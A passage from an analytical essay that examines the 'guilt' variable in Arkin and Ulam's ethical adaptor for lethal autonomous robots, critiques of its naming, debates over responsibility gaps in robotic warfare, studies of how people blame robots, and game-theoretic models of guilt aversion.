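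Arkin could object that the adaptor does revise the robot's moral assessment of lethal actions. In the formal notation, the set of lethal actions that the robot may ethically take becomes empty when the guilt value exceeds its maximum, and one could read this as the robot reclassifying those actions from acceptable to unacceptable.

But the change has nothing to do with what makes one attack better or worse than another. A strike on an isolated tank in a desert becomes as unacceptable as a strike beside a school, and an operator's override makes both acceptable again. Only the robot's permission to fire changes. The robot would meet Cogley's standard if, for example, it raised its damage forecasts for bombs near buildings like the one it had just destroyed.

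The full design comes closer to meeting Cogley's definition, because the after-action review could add new prohibitions. But the definition requires the robot's own record of the wrong to cause the revision. If human investigators read the mission log, find the fault and write a new rule, they have learned from the mistake, and the guilt variable has alerted them to it.

Cogley's standard for guilt isn't especially demanding. A program that screens abusive comments could arguably meet it. Moderators tell the program that it wrongly let a threat through, the size of the correction depends on how bad the error was, and the program then classifies similar comments differently. Few people would say the program feels guilty. The adaptor falls short even of this standard, which may be too generous to show that a machine has guilt.

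### Hopeful names

Complaints about names like this are older than the ethical adaptor. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised researchers who gave their programs and data structures names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He wrote that a researcher who does this assumes what needs to be proved and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). He called such names "wishful mnemonics", which describe what programmers would like the program to do instead of what it does (Paine, 2009, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*). McDermott suggested calling the program "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 understood anything. He admitted to making the same mistakes himself.

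His test is easy to apply here. G0034 is a number that starts at zero and rises when a strike does more damage than forecast or when somebody on the robot's side complains. When it passes a preset level, a class of weapons stops working. A reader who knew only this would probably guess that G0034 belonged to a safety cut-out or a system of penalty points, and would have little reason to think of guilt.

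Calling this state guilt can give the wrong impression even if engineers mean the word only as shorthand. Mitchell makes this point about IBM's claim that its Watson program could "read" medical texts. She argues that such shorthand can mislead the public and journalists, and can shape how experts think about their own systems without their noticing. She finds the same problem in the names of tests. Researchers named some tests after general abilities such as reading comprehension, although the tests measured only narrow versions of those abilities, and headlines then announced that computers were becoming better readers than people.

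By McDermott's test, "ethical" may be a more hopeful name than "guilt". Arkin's notation calls the lethal actions still open to the robot "ethical", without a footnote cautioning readers about the word. After the first strike kills two noncombatants, missile attacks stay in that set because the guilt variable is below the threshold for missiles. An operator would see these attacks labeled as ethical, though the program has checked only that they are within limits somebody chose.

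*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, contains a disclaimer much like Arkin's. It uses words like "want" in "a purely behaviorist sense", to describe only how the agents behave. This works fairly well for wanting, because an agent that tries one route to a goal, fails and tries another does behave like something that wants to reach it. It works less well for the adaptor. Even if "guilt" describes only behaviour, the robot has to behave like a guilty person, and it does so only by holding back, whereas people who feel guilty do many other things too.

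This mismatch could affect an operator's decisions. An operator who sees the robot's guilt level jump after a bad strike may assume it will be more careful next time, as they would of a shaken soldier. In the scenario, the robot's next attack used the same estimator and killed more noncombatants than forecast. An operator who saw "excess damage: 57.75" instead would have less reason to expect the robot to be more careful, and more reason to call it back.

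Moral words may also imply that the robot itself can answer for the harm. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025), a study of text that software produces, suggests that apologising or taking the blame might make a system seem able to be held accountable. The adaptor produces no apologies, but a guilt reading next to a casualty report could have a similar effect.

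### Matthias on the governor

The philosopher Andreas Matthias objects to the whole vocabulary. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he argues that comparing the ethical governor to a steam-engine governor is "dangerously misleading". Most of his points about the ethical governor also apply to the adaptor, some more strongly.

Matthias points to a conflict of interest that did not arise with Watt's governor. The owner of a steam engine has every reason to want the governor to work, since the engine might otherwise destroy itself, but an army's interests are mixed. In *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch*, an interview by Reisener and Lehr (2012), he adds that impartial moral rules would occasionally favour the enemy, so a military has a motive to install an interpretation of them that favours its own side. The infinite weight on friendly casualties, though only a placeholder, is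 at least consistent with this worry.

Matthias also rejects the idea that morality consists of correcting deviations from a reference action, as a governor corrects an engine's speed. The adaptor closely fits this description, because it measures the gap between an outcome and a forecast and reacts when the gap is too large. But it is a poor governor, because it leaves the forecasts as inaccurate as they were, while a steam governor adjusts the steam supply until the engine returns to the right speed.

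His most interesting objection is that this picture leaves out conscience and dissent. Guilt sometimes turns a soldier against the orders that led to the killing, or against the war itself. That is part of its moral value, though armies may not welcome it. The adaptor can never do this because the people who give the robot its orders also choose the level at which it stops, and they can override it. The magazine's claim that a robot "may refuse to fight" is misleading for the same reason. Calling this state "guilt" suggests that the machine has an independent conscience, when its restraint comes entirely from its chain of command.

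Matthias also objects that such systems confuse laws, just-war rules, rules of engagement and moral rules. In the Reisener and Lehr interview, he gives an example from rules of engagement for the Kosovo conflict, which Arkin quotes in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, while another makes enemy aircraft flying over enemy territory legitimate targets. Matthias says the second rule, read literally, would include civilian airliners. A human officer would probably see what the rule meant, but someone must first resolve the contradiction for a program.

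He fears that an unknown group of programmers will make moral decisions about war. Because officials draw up the rules of engagement in secret and the code that implements them is also secret, these decisions would escape public scrutiny and democratic control. He wants the code to be public, and independent outsiders to design its moral parts instead of the military.

The charge of secrecy is unfair to the prototype. Arkin and colleagues published the formula and the weights, said that the weights were arbitrary, and welcomed public discussion of robot ethics. Matthias's worry is more serious for a deployed version, because its thresholds would reveal how much harm a robot could do before it lost its weapons, and no army would readily tell an enemy that. But calling the state something other than guilt would not solve this problem, since a secret "damage limiter" would escape scrutiny just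 as easily. The moral label is a smaller danger, because people may ask fewer questions about a weapon if they hear that it has a conscience.

When asked whether a machine could face sanctions as a person can, Matthias replied that he did not think we could approach machines with concepts like *Schuld*. The German word can mean guilt in the sense of culpability, so he was not commenting on Arkin's variable, but his reasoning is still relevant to it. He said that a convict may leave prison no better than before, but engineers who reprogram a machine can reliably prevent a particular error from happening again. If so, reprogramming does what a human being needs guilt for, and does it more directly. His claim is less clearly right for systems that learn from large amounts of data, where a correction can have side effects. But Arkin's architecture consists largely of written rules and a damage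 estimator, which engineers can inspect and change.

### Is artificial emotion deceptive?

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, is more sympathetic to artificial emotions. He has argued that rules alone might produce dangerous "psychopathic" robots. He writes in *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2015) that an autonomous military robot without emotions would lack true moral capacity and be a great moral threat. He does not think the robot has to feel the emotions, because people also judge one another's feelings by how they appear.

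He divides the charge of deception into three separate claims and answers each:

- *The robot intends to deceive.* It can't, because intention requires consciousness. Its designers may want people to respond to it as if it had emotions, but that is not always wrong. Nobody objects to children's films in which bears talk and have feelings.
- *Its emotions are not real.* They are certainly artificial, but this may not matter to people who enjoy dealing with the robot. The idea that human emotions express a true inner self is itself a fairly recent, Romantic one.
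- *It pretends to be something it is not.* This assumes a sharp line between what a thing is and how it appears, which some philosophers reject. The same robot can appear as a machine in a laboratory and as a companion at home.

Coeckelbergh suggests asking whether an emotional response is appropriate to its social setting instead of whether it is authentic. He still advises today's designers to avoid giving the impression of deceit if they want people to trust their robots.

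His answers suit companions and toys better than weapons. A child who enjoys a talking bear does not rely on the bear's feelings to stay safe, but an operator may use the guilt level to decide whether an armed machine should stay in the field. It therefore matters a great deal whether the word "guilt" accurately conveys what the machine will do.

The adaptor also does badly on Coeckelbergh's criterion. A helicopter pilot who learned that a bomb had killed two bystanders, switched to missiles and carried on with the patrol would strike most people as callous. An appropriate response might include calling for medical help, warning others or at least stopping to find out what went wrong. The adaptor also gives people near the robot no appearance of emotion, since a helicopter with a guilt level of 57.75 looks the same to a villager on the ground as one with a level of zero. If Coeckelbergh is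 right that rule-following military robots are dangerous because they lack even the appearance of emotion, the adaptor does not remove the danger.

*Emotions in Relation* (Damiano and Dumouchel, 2020) similarly replaces the question of whether robots can have emotions with whether they can "affectively coordinate" with people, which roughly means adjusting to each other through emotional exchange. The adaptor does little of this. Friendly personnel can criticise the robot, and an operator can see and override its guilt level, but criticism only changes a number, and the civilians the robot has harmed take no part in the exchange.

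The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises a different worry, about people's attachment to machines, in a paper on robot dogs that Arkin cites. In an interview published by Fondazione Bassetti, Arkin says of this kind of work that "we are deliberately creating an affective state in people", in ways that some might consider unethical. Robert and Linda Sparrow take the argument further in a 2006 paper on care robots for old people that Coeckelbergh quotes. They argue that people who feel loved by a robot are usually happy because they are mistaken about it, and that "we have a duty to see the world as it is."

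Coeckelbergh doubts that the duty the Sparrows describe exists, and finds it paternalistic to tell someone who is content with a robot that the experience is an illusion. He has a point about companion robots, since the person who holds the false belief also enjoys it. With an armed robot, however, the operator's false belief may harm a civilian. Operators are unlikely to love an armed helicopter, so affection is a smaller danger than misplaced confidence in its restraint, which could get people killed. That risk is enough to support the Sparrows' duty without a special theory of reality.

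### What can be said for the word?

One defence of the word "guilt" is that it credits the psychologists whose work Arkin and Ulam used, but they can be credited without calling the state guilt. It would be misleading to hide where the formula came from. However, the adaptor kept only the outline of Smits and De Boeck's model and replaced what it measured, so a phrase such as "adapted from a model of guilt" gives them all the credit they are due.

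A better defence is that familiar words help people understand a machine. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), a review of AI systems that record their own reasoning, describes an argument for building a system's model of itself from everyday psychological terms. People anthropomorphise AI agents anyway, so a self-model that matches human reasoning should make an agent more predictable and easier to control and work with. An operator in a hurry may well understand "guilt is high" faster than a table of damage estimates.

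However, a psychological term makes a machine more predictable only if the machine does what the term leads people to expect. "Guilt" correctly leads people to expect that the robot will hold back after doing harm, and hold back more after doing more harm. It also leads them to expect, wrongly, that the robot will be more careful in its next attack, regret deaths it foresaw and perhaps try to help the injured. "Excess damage score" is a duller name, but an operator could guess most of what the variable does from it.

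The word "guilt" may also have helped the researchers, since thinking about guilt leads a designer to ask what else it does. The planned learning stage looks like one result. McDermott's rule would still allow this, because a laboratory can take ideas from guilt without using the name until a program's behavior justifies it.

Experiments could partly settle how much the name matters in practice. Arkin cites work by Celso de Melo and colleagues in which people recognised moral emotions in robot-like avatars, and these emotions improved the interaction. But that work didn't test the effect of a name, because the avatars displayed emotions, while the adaptor attaches an emotional word to a number. The simulated helicopter mission did not compare different labels either.

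A simple, direct test would have two groups of trained operators supervise the same simulated mission, one with a display that reads "guilt" and the other with one that reads "excess damage". After the first bad strike, the researchers would ask the operators how accurate they expected the next forecast to be, and record how many recalled the robot or overrode the restriction. The correct answer is that the next forecast will be no more accurate than the last. If the operators who saw "guilt" expected an improvement more often, or left the robot in the field more often, that would be reason enough to take the word off the display.

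## Does a robot with guilt change who is responsible?

A soldier who feels guilty usually accepts that he is to blame, so a robot with guilt might seem able to take the blame for what it does. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a case that later writers often return to, in which an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The attack is deliberate, and the machine has a reason for it, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when there is no pilot.

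### Sparrow's responsibility gap

His answer is that nobody fits, and he concludes that armies should not use such weapons. The argument has five premises:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers of a highly autonomous weapon are not responsible for its choices unless they were negligent, because they can neither predict nor control them.
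3. The commanding officer is not responsible either, because an order influences what the machine does but does not determine it.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. There are no other plausible candidates.

The first premise is about respect for the enemy. Sparrow thinks that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war, but he objects to weapons that make it normal for nobody to be to blame.

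Sparrow defends the second premise by comparing programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The third premise is harder to defend, because an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow agrees that officers should be responsible for existing weapons, even unpredictable ones. He thinks blaming the officer becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets. An army could still hold the officer responsible, but it would then be treating its own side unjustly.

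The fourth premise sets a very high standard. We could dock a robot's wages or give it electric shocks, but Sparrow counts this as punishment only if the robot suffers in a way that moves us, so that we would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk. He expects robots to remain for the foreseeable future like child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too immature to be held responsible for what they do.

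Arkin's robot does not fit the second and third premises well. Its prohibitions are written rules that engineers can inspect and that do not change during a mission. The governor should block an attack on surrendering soldiers, so the robot would bomb the column only if it failed to recognise the surrender or if people overrode it. That is much closer to the artillery case. The guilt variable would add little, because it also depends on the robot recognising the surrender.

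### The wish to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher describes a related problem outside war. People who are harmed look for a wrongdoer to blame. As robots cause more of the harm, there will often be no such wrongdoer, because the robot lacks the mental states that blame requires and its makers neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it. Danaher calls this a retribution gap, because people want to punish someone but have no fitting target.

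Danaher supports the psychological half of this argument with experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's norms, even when doing so left them worse off. People also tended to match the punishment to how blameworthy the offender was, even if they said they favoured deterrence. Compensation is easier to arrange, since the law can make a manufacturer pay regardless of fault, but an insurance payment will not satisfy someone who wants a guilty person to suffer.

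Danaher concedes that no deserving person escapes punishment in this gap. But people risk punishing somebody anyway, and in an army that could easily be a junior operator. Danaher also considers whether people might blame the robot, as Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*. If they did, companies would have a motive to build robots that draw blame away from them, and a display that reads "guilt" would be an easy way to do this.

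### Cogley's answer

Cogley, in The Gradient, rejects Sparrow's fourth premise. He argues that a robot can deserve blame, and something like punishment, without being able to suffer:

1. To be useful, a military robot must respond to criticism and blame, which it does through machine guilt.
2. An agent deserves blame when blame can do its work on that agent. Part of this work is to mark an action as wrong, and part is to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it.
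3. A robot that acts wrongly, registers the criticism and tells its critics that it is changing its assessments is a suitable target on both counts. It is therefore morally responsible within its domain.
4. Common reasons for punishing people then apply to it as well. Punishment can deter, restore trust, express condemnation and teach.

Cogley accepts that treatment which causes no harm may not strictly count as punishment, so he uses "punish*" to mean disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. Punishment may have to hurt people because the pain of guilt is what changes them, but a robot could improve without that pain. Cogley suspects that anyone who still objects that the robot does not suffer wants to see wrongdoers in pain, and he thinks this wish should make us question how we punish people. Using a robot that feels no pain also avoids Sparrow's dilemma, because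 an army that sends it to war does not endanger a being with moral claims.

Cogley thinks programmers and commanders who acted wrongly should be punished too, but his argument concerns cases in which they did nothing wrong.

The first step shows that a robot needs feedback, but not that the feedback has to be blame. The robot can learn what to correct from the sentence "That building was a school", and an angry voice adds at most information about how serious the error was. Cogley concedes at the end that engineers could build robots that revise their assessments as soon as someone reports a wrong, so nobody would need to punish them.

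The second and third steps partly assume what they are meant to prove. Blame accurately marks a robot's action as wrong only if the robot did wrong, rather than just causing something bad, and whether a robot can do wrong is the point in dispute. The argument therefore depends heavily on acknowledgement.

### Is correcting an error the same as answering for it?

*Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior* (St Amant, Brewer and Fields, 2018), a technical note from the US Army Research Laboratory, uses the philosopher Angela Smith's account of responsibility. On this account, a responsible agent can be called on to justify what it did, and it earns praise or blame depending on how well it does so.

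Suppose an inquiry asks the robot why it bombed the column. An answerable agent could give its reason, admit that it was bad or argue that the charge is unfair. Correcting an error requires none of this. If an angry driver reports a closed bridge to a navigation app, the app will send the next driver another way, but it has not answered for the first driver's missed flight. The dead soldiers' relatives are also asking about something that has already happened, and a software revision affects only future attacks.

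An answerable agent must also be able to reject blame. If a robot revises its assessments after every rebuke, an officer who is angry that it held its fire can teach it that holding fire was wrong. Cogley could require the robot to tell fair criticism from unfair and to defend its decisions. A robot that met this requirement would be much closer to answerability, but the requirement is far more demanding than machine guilt.

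St Amant and colleagues think that even a robot able to explain itself would fall short, because it would not care. They imagine a man, John, who knows right from wrong but cannot care about anything. People would worry about having him around even if he had always behaved well. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because indifference in a person is a warning that they may behave badly, whereas a robot's conduct may not depend on caring at all. Cogley can reasonably say that a reliable robot is safe without caring. But an acknowledgement of wrongdoing is supposed to mean something to the person wronged, and a robot's message that certain values have changed means very little.

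The case for punishment* has a different weakness. St Amant and colleagues point out that the robot under investigation may be an exact copy of the one that did the harm, or may have received new software since. Destroying one robot leaves its copies as dangerous as before. Correcting all of them is sensible engineering, but it changes machines that have harmed nobody, so it does not resemble punishing an offender. Destroying the robot in public might still express condemnation. The army would lose some equipment, and an apology or a trial could express the same thing.

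Cogley also dismisses retribution too quickly. Many of its defenders believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to their fault, which is different from enjoying their pain. Someone can hold that belief about people and deny that anything a robot does could make it deserve to suffer.

Machine guilt could even widen the responsibility gap. A robot that rewrites its own moral assessments in response to blame moves further from what its programmers wrote and its commander ordered. Sparrow excuses these people because they do not control the machine's choices, so the case against them weakens as the robot learns. The gap would then remain unless the robot itself could properly be blamed. Arkin and colleagues avoid this problem by ruling out learning during a mission, which keeps the robot predictable but leaves it far short of what Cogley would call responsible.

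### Tracing the harm back to people

The opposing view is that a human should always be held responsible. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and nobody doubts that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed. Someone who lets a learner drive alone is negligent, even if the learner is close to passing the test. In the same way, people who send a robot to kill are responsible even if the robot is nearly competent.

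Simpson and Müller do accept another kind of gap. Engineers design a bridge to withstand certain conditions, because a bridge that could survive anything would cost too much. If it collapses in rain expected only once in 300 years, people may die without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller think some deaths caused by robots could be like this, and that these deaths are acceptable if regulators set a proper standard of reliability and the risk is shared fairly.

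Cogley replies that a battalion with better training than its predecessors might also meet such a standard, but a soldier in it who committed a war crime would still deserve blame. This is a good objection if robots become as autonomous as soldiers. Cogley agrees that the engineering approach is enough for current weapons and those likely to appear soon.

St Amant and colleagues look for the responsible people in three groups: those who plan and command the operation, those who build and test the robot, and those who design the procedures and training for working with it. A person in any group is accountable only if they could foresee the moral risk and had an alternative.

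Their example is a supply convoy in Iraq in which a driverless truck hits a young man who steps into the road. He might be crossing or trying to stop the convoy for an ambush. If the truck failed to detect him in ordinary conditions, the people who set up the operation are accountable. If the designers had not told the commander about the sensors' limits, they share the responsibility. If a sudden dust storm hid him, nobody may be to blame. The method identifies whom to question, but the researchers leave open how to weigh the evidence against each person.

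*Lethal Military Robots* (Royakkers and Olsthoorn, 2018) also assigns responsibility first to the commander, and suggests legal liability for designers when a robot malfunctions. It cites a robotic gun that killed nine soldiers and seriously injured fourteen in South Africa in 2007. It adds that militaries rarely hold designers responsible for accidents caused by poor design, so a formal chain of responsibility can have no consequences for the people in it.

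The engineer Mary Cummings warned that an ethical governor could become a "moral buffer", allowing operators to tell themselves that the machine had made the decision. Royakkers and Olsthoorn fear that operators who only monitor a system will rely on it too much, and may lose so much control that it becomes unreasonable to hold them responsible. The software would then have created a gap in responsibility.

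### Who answers for the adaptor?

The adaptor does not have machine guilt in Cogley's sense, because it never changes how the robot judges an attack. So even his theory gives no reason to blame this robot, and on both views responsibility falls on the people around it.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the guilt formula | Designers | How much harm the robot can do before it loses a weapon |
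| Importance of the mission | Those who plan and command it | A label that can halve the guilt from a strike |
| Criticism of the robot | Operators and other friendly personnel | Complaints they made, and those they failed to make |
| Override | The operator | Harm the robot does after it regains its weapons |
| After-action review | Human reviewers | Returning a faulty robot to service |

These people can affect one another's decisions. A commander who calls every mission highly important makes the designers' weights less effective. Soldiers who want the robot's firepower have a reason not to complain about it. Reviewers who report to the commander may prefer to blame the software. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can solve the problem of attributing responsibility. Here it can do so only if the robot's log shows who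 chose each number and when, because otherwise each person can blame a number that someone else chose.

A high guilt level is useful evidence against the people in charge. In the helicopter scenario, nobody had a specific reason to expect civilian deaths before the first strike, but the jump in the guilt level afterwards was a warning about the robot's next forecast. An operator who saw that reading and could have recalled the robot meets both of St Amant's conditions for the second strike.

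People may treat the robot's guilt as reducing their own responsibility. An operator could say that the guilt system had taken away the bombs and left the missiles, so the missiles must have been safe. A designer could say that the software worked as intended. A commander could tell the victims' families that the robot had lost all its weapons, as though it had been punished. Each statement might be true, but none explains why people let the robot attack again.

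### What does a signature settle?

Arkin's answer to Sparrow is the responsibility advisor. Arkin and colleagues agree that someone must be responsible and argue that software can make the assignment explicit. Their prototype takes an operator through five steps before a mission:

1. The operator enters a name, military ID number and date of last training, and the system checks them.
2. The operator chooses from a list of missions that a commander has already approved.
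3. The system explains each obligation to use force in plain language. After each one it presents related cases from the news, with the laws of war that apply.
4. It does the same for any prohibition that is new or has changed since the operator's training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

To override a ban on firing, two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must send separate coded authorisations. The operator must also check off an explanation of each rule the attack would break. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. From that point, Arkin and colleagues regard the robot as an extension of the soldier, and its operators must accept full responsibility. One person can stop the robot from firing without giving an explanation. The researchers also say it might be wiser not to allow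 overrides of the ban at all. Their paper describes this procedure for the governor's prohibitions. Reactivating a weapon that the adaptor has switched off would need an equally demanding procedure.

A member of the research team tested the prototype by logging in as a naive user. One of the two missions resembled video footage in which an Apache helicopter crew shoots three insurgents and is then told to kill the one who is only wounded. The advisor displayed the correct obligations and prohibitions, which shows that the screens worked but not that a tired operator would read them. The researchers were still studying whether the advice makes people follow the laws of war more closely.

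With a record like this, investigators would know after a bad strike who had accepted the mission and what that person had seen. But Sparrow never doubted that an army could name an officer. He objected that holding the officer responsible would be unfair, and the record does not resolve that objection, because typing a name does not give anyone control over a machine that chooses its own targets.

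Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high enough standing could give a "blank check", consenting in advance to take responsibility for whatever the robot does. As Royakkers and Olsthoorn explain the idea, the officer trades some freedom for the prestige of high rank, and if nobody will accept the trade, the robot should not be deployed. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint of unfairness, provided the officer is free to refuse. It also gives senior people a strong motive to ask how reliable the robot is.

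The advisor may collect the wrong person's signature, because the operator who types their name may be following orders and have little real choice. The five steps also cover obligations and prohibitions but not the weights or thresholds of the guilt formula, so an operator could accept responsibility for a mission without knowing how many civilians the robot could kill before it had to stop. A better version would display the weights and thresholds and require the designer and the commander to sign for them separately. Such a record could nearly close the responsibility gap for a robot with written rules and a limited mission, but a robot that learns in the field would have changed since they signed.

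### Whom do people blame?

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested how ordinary people judge an artificial agent. They recruited 614 people in the United States online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 513 after excluding those who failed an attention check or answered too fast. Each person read one of twelve versions of a story, with about 43 readers per version. In the story, "Jarvis" fertilises a farm's potato fields and pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot able to make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. The pollution either made many people ill because the season was dry or did no harm because of heavy rain.

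Participants used seven-point scales to rate how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether he knew about the pollution and wanted it. The table gives the size of two effects as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation in answers that a factor explains after allowing for other factors.

| Judgment | Employee, company or robot | Stated to know or not |
|---|---|---|
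| Wrongness | 0.001 | 0.189 |
| Blame | 0.038 | 0.219 |
| Knowledge | 0.009 | 0.574 |
| Desire | 0.006 | 0.132 |

What Jarvis knew affected participants' judgments far more than whether Jarvis was a robot, an employee or a company. The type of agent had a statistically significant overall effect only on blame, and that effect was small. Participants also rated wordings such as "knew" and "had information". Their preferences did not differ significantly between the three types of agent, so there was no sign that they used "knew" more loosely for the robot.

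Oddly, when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, and less than a robot that had taken the same risk without harming anyone. The difference between the two robots was barely significant when the robot knew of the danger (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078), so the finding needs replication. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once real harm occurs, people look for a human who is truly responsible. If so, an army could not count on the public to direct its anger at a robot with guilt.

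Stuart and Kneer cite a 2019 study by Malle, Magar and Scheutz of a dilemma about a lethal strike, in which people blamed a robot more than a human for some harmful decisions. People may be less ready to accept a robot's justification. The fertiliser study, which involved polluted water, did not reproduce that pattern. Whether people blame a robot more or less than a person may therefore depend on the situation, and results from a farming scenario are a poor basis for predicting reactions to an air strike.

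Such studies can help predict whom the public, or perhaps a court, will want to blame, but not who deserves the blame. In an experiment that Cogley cites, a robot called Robovie wrongly told people that they had lost a game, and 65% of them held it at least partly accountable, although the experimenters were secretly controlling it. Danaher mentions another experiment in which people blamed a delivery robot less if it explained what it was doing, though the explanation had no bearing on whether it was at fault. Blaming an organisation may not satisfy people. Danaher recalls that after the financial crisis of 2008 many wanted individual bankers punished, not only their banks.

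The adaptor's effect depends partly on how soldiers criticise the robot, since their criticism feeds into its guilt level. Stuart and Kneer warn that if people blame a machine less when it does more harm, a machine that learns from blame could become more likely to make dangerous choices. The adaptor avoids that risk because it does not learn. But if soldiers react as the participants did, they would complain most mildly after the worst strikes, and the robot would keep its weapons for longer.

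## Can anticipated guilt prevent a harm before it happens?

The ethical adaptor's guilt follows a harm, so it cannot protect the first victims. People, however, often avoid doing wrong because they expect to feel guilty. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) lists this as one of three kinds of behaviour linked to guilt. A programmer can imitate it by giving an agent a penalty for guilt, which the agent subtracts from an action's benefits before it chooses. Game theorists had worked out such a penalty before Arkin and Ulam built the adaptor, and researchers have since used it in learning programs.

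### Guilt as a cost

Guilt aversion is a preference for not giving others less than one believes they expect. *Promises & Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested the idea with a game for two players, A and B. If A stays out, each player gets $5. If A goes in, B can either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. If B rolls, B gets $10 and A gets $12, or nothing if the die shows a one, so A gets $10 on average.

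A selfish B keeps the $14. A guilt-averse B also considers what A was hoping for. Suppose B believes that A puts the probability of a roll at τ. A then expects 10τ dollars, and loses all of it if B doesn't roll. If θ is B's sensitivity to guilt, B rolls when

14 − 10θτ < 10, or θ > 0.4/τ

Here θ is a weight, so a higher value means more guilt, whereas in the adaptor's formula θ is a threshold and a higher value means less. If B is sure that A trusts him completely, his choice changes at θ = 0.4. It changes at 0.8 if he thinks A gives him even odds, and at 4 if he thinks A gives him one chance in ten. If he thinks A expects nothing, no value of θ is high enough.

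In the experiment, 44% of Bs chose to roll when the players could not communicate, and 67% rolled when B could first send A a message. Messages from A to B made no significant difference. Bs who rolled also gave higher guesses of how much A had expected them to roll. Without messages, their average guess was 54%, against 40% among Bs who kept the money. With messages from B, the figures were 73% and 45%. This fits guilt aversion, but the researchers asked for the guesses after the Bs had chosen, so some Bs may have assumed that others expected what they had just done.

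*Guilt in Games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2007) extended the idea from this one game to games in general. In its definition, a player lets another down if his choice leaves her with less money than she expected before play began. Because nobody can be guilty of what other people do, the paper counts only the part of her disappointment that he could have avoided, a limit the adaptor does not have.

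They also define a second kind, guilt from blame, in which a player cares only about how much the other person blames him. In their example, Ann and Bob can each steal $2 from Cleo, who sees only that her money has gone. If θ is between 1 and 2, simple guilt can keep both of them honest, but guilt from blame cannot, because Cleo does not know whom to blame and at least one of them can expect to bear no more than half the blame. An armed robot that responded only to blame would have the same weakness wherever victims could not tell whose aircraft had hit them.

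Even simple guilt differs from concern for someone's welfare. Suppose Ann chooses for Bob between a safe $5 and a gamble that pays $12 or nothing with equal chances. If Bob expects her to gamble, he expects $6 on average. The gamble disappoints him by $6 half the time, or $3 on average, while the safe option always disappoints him by $1. A guilt-averse Ann with no money of her own at stake therefore picks the safe option, although it is worth less to Bob.

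### Guilt in learning agents

Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, built a penalty for anticipated guilt into programs that learn by trial and error. They used the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. The table gives the payoffs from one of their experiments, with the program's own payoff first.

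| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 40, 40 | 0, 30 |
| Agent hunts hare | 30, 0 | 20, 20 |

The two stable outcomes are for both hunters to hunt stag or both to hunt hare, since neither then gains by switching alone. Hunting stag together brings a higher reward, but hunting hare is safer because it always yields at least 20. Selfish learners often end up hunting hare.

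To the agent's ordinary reward, Nguyen and colleagues added a psychological one:

psychological reward = −θ × max(0, what the partner expected − what the partner received)

Suppose the partner hunts hare, and the agent believes that the partner expects 25. If the agent also hunts hare, it earns 20, but the partner gets 5 less than expected, so the agent's total is 20 − 5θ. If the agent hunts stag, it earns nothing, but the partner gets 30 and is not disappointed. The agent therefore switches to stag once θ is above 4. This threshold depends on what the agent thinks the partner expects.

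| What the agent thinks the partner expects | θ needed to switch to stag |
|---|---|
| 20 or less | No value is enough |
| 21 | 20 |
| 25 | 4 |
| 30 or more | 2 |

When the partner hunts stag, the agent prefers stag anyway. So if both agents have a high enough θ and each believes the other expects more than 20, hunting stag together is the only stable outcome.

The condition about expectations is a serious limit. If both agents think that each of them will hunt stag with probability p, each expects 30p² − 10p + 20, which exceeds 20 only if p is above one third. Agents that expect little of each other therefore have nothing to feel guilty about. Battigalli and Dufwenberg had already proved more generally that, in games where everyone moves at once and chance plays no part, any stable outcome without randomised choices stays stable when guilt is added, because people get what they expect. *Expectation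 vs. Reality* (2024), which concerns the formal verification of such games, likewise defines equilibrium as requiring beliefs to match actual play. Guilt therefore doesn't remove the bad outcome in the stag hunt, but it can steer agents away from it while they are still learning and their expectations are high enough.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their agents in several settings:

- With the payoffs above and θ set to 200, they compared agents that updated their beliefs about what the partner expected with guilt-averse agents that did not. After 500 steps the first group cooperated more, especially when both agents had started with a low probability of hunting stag.
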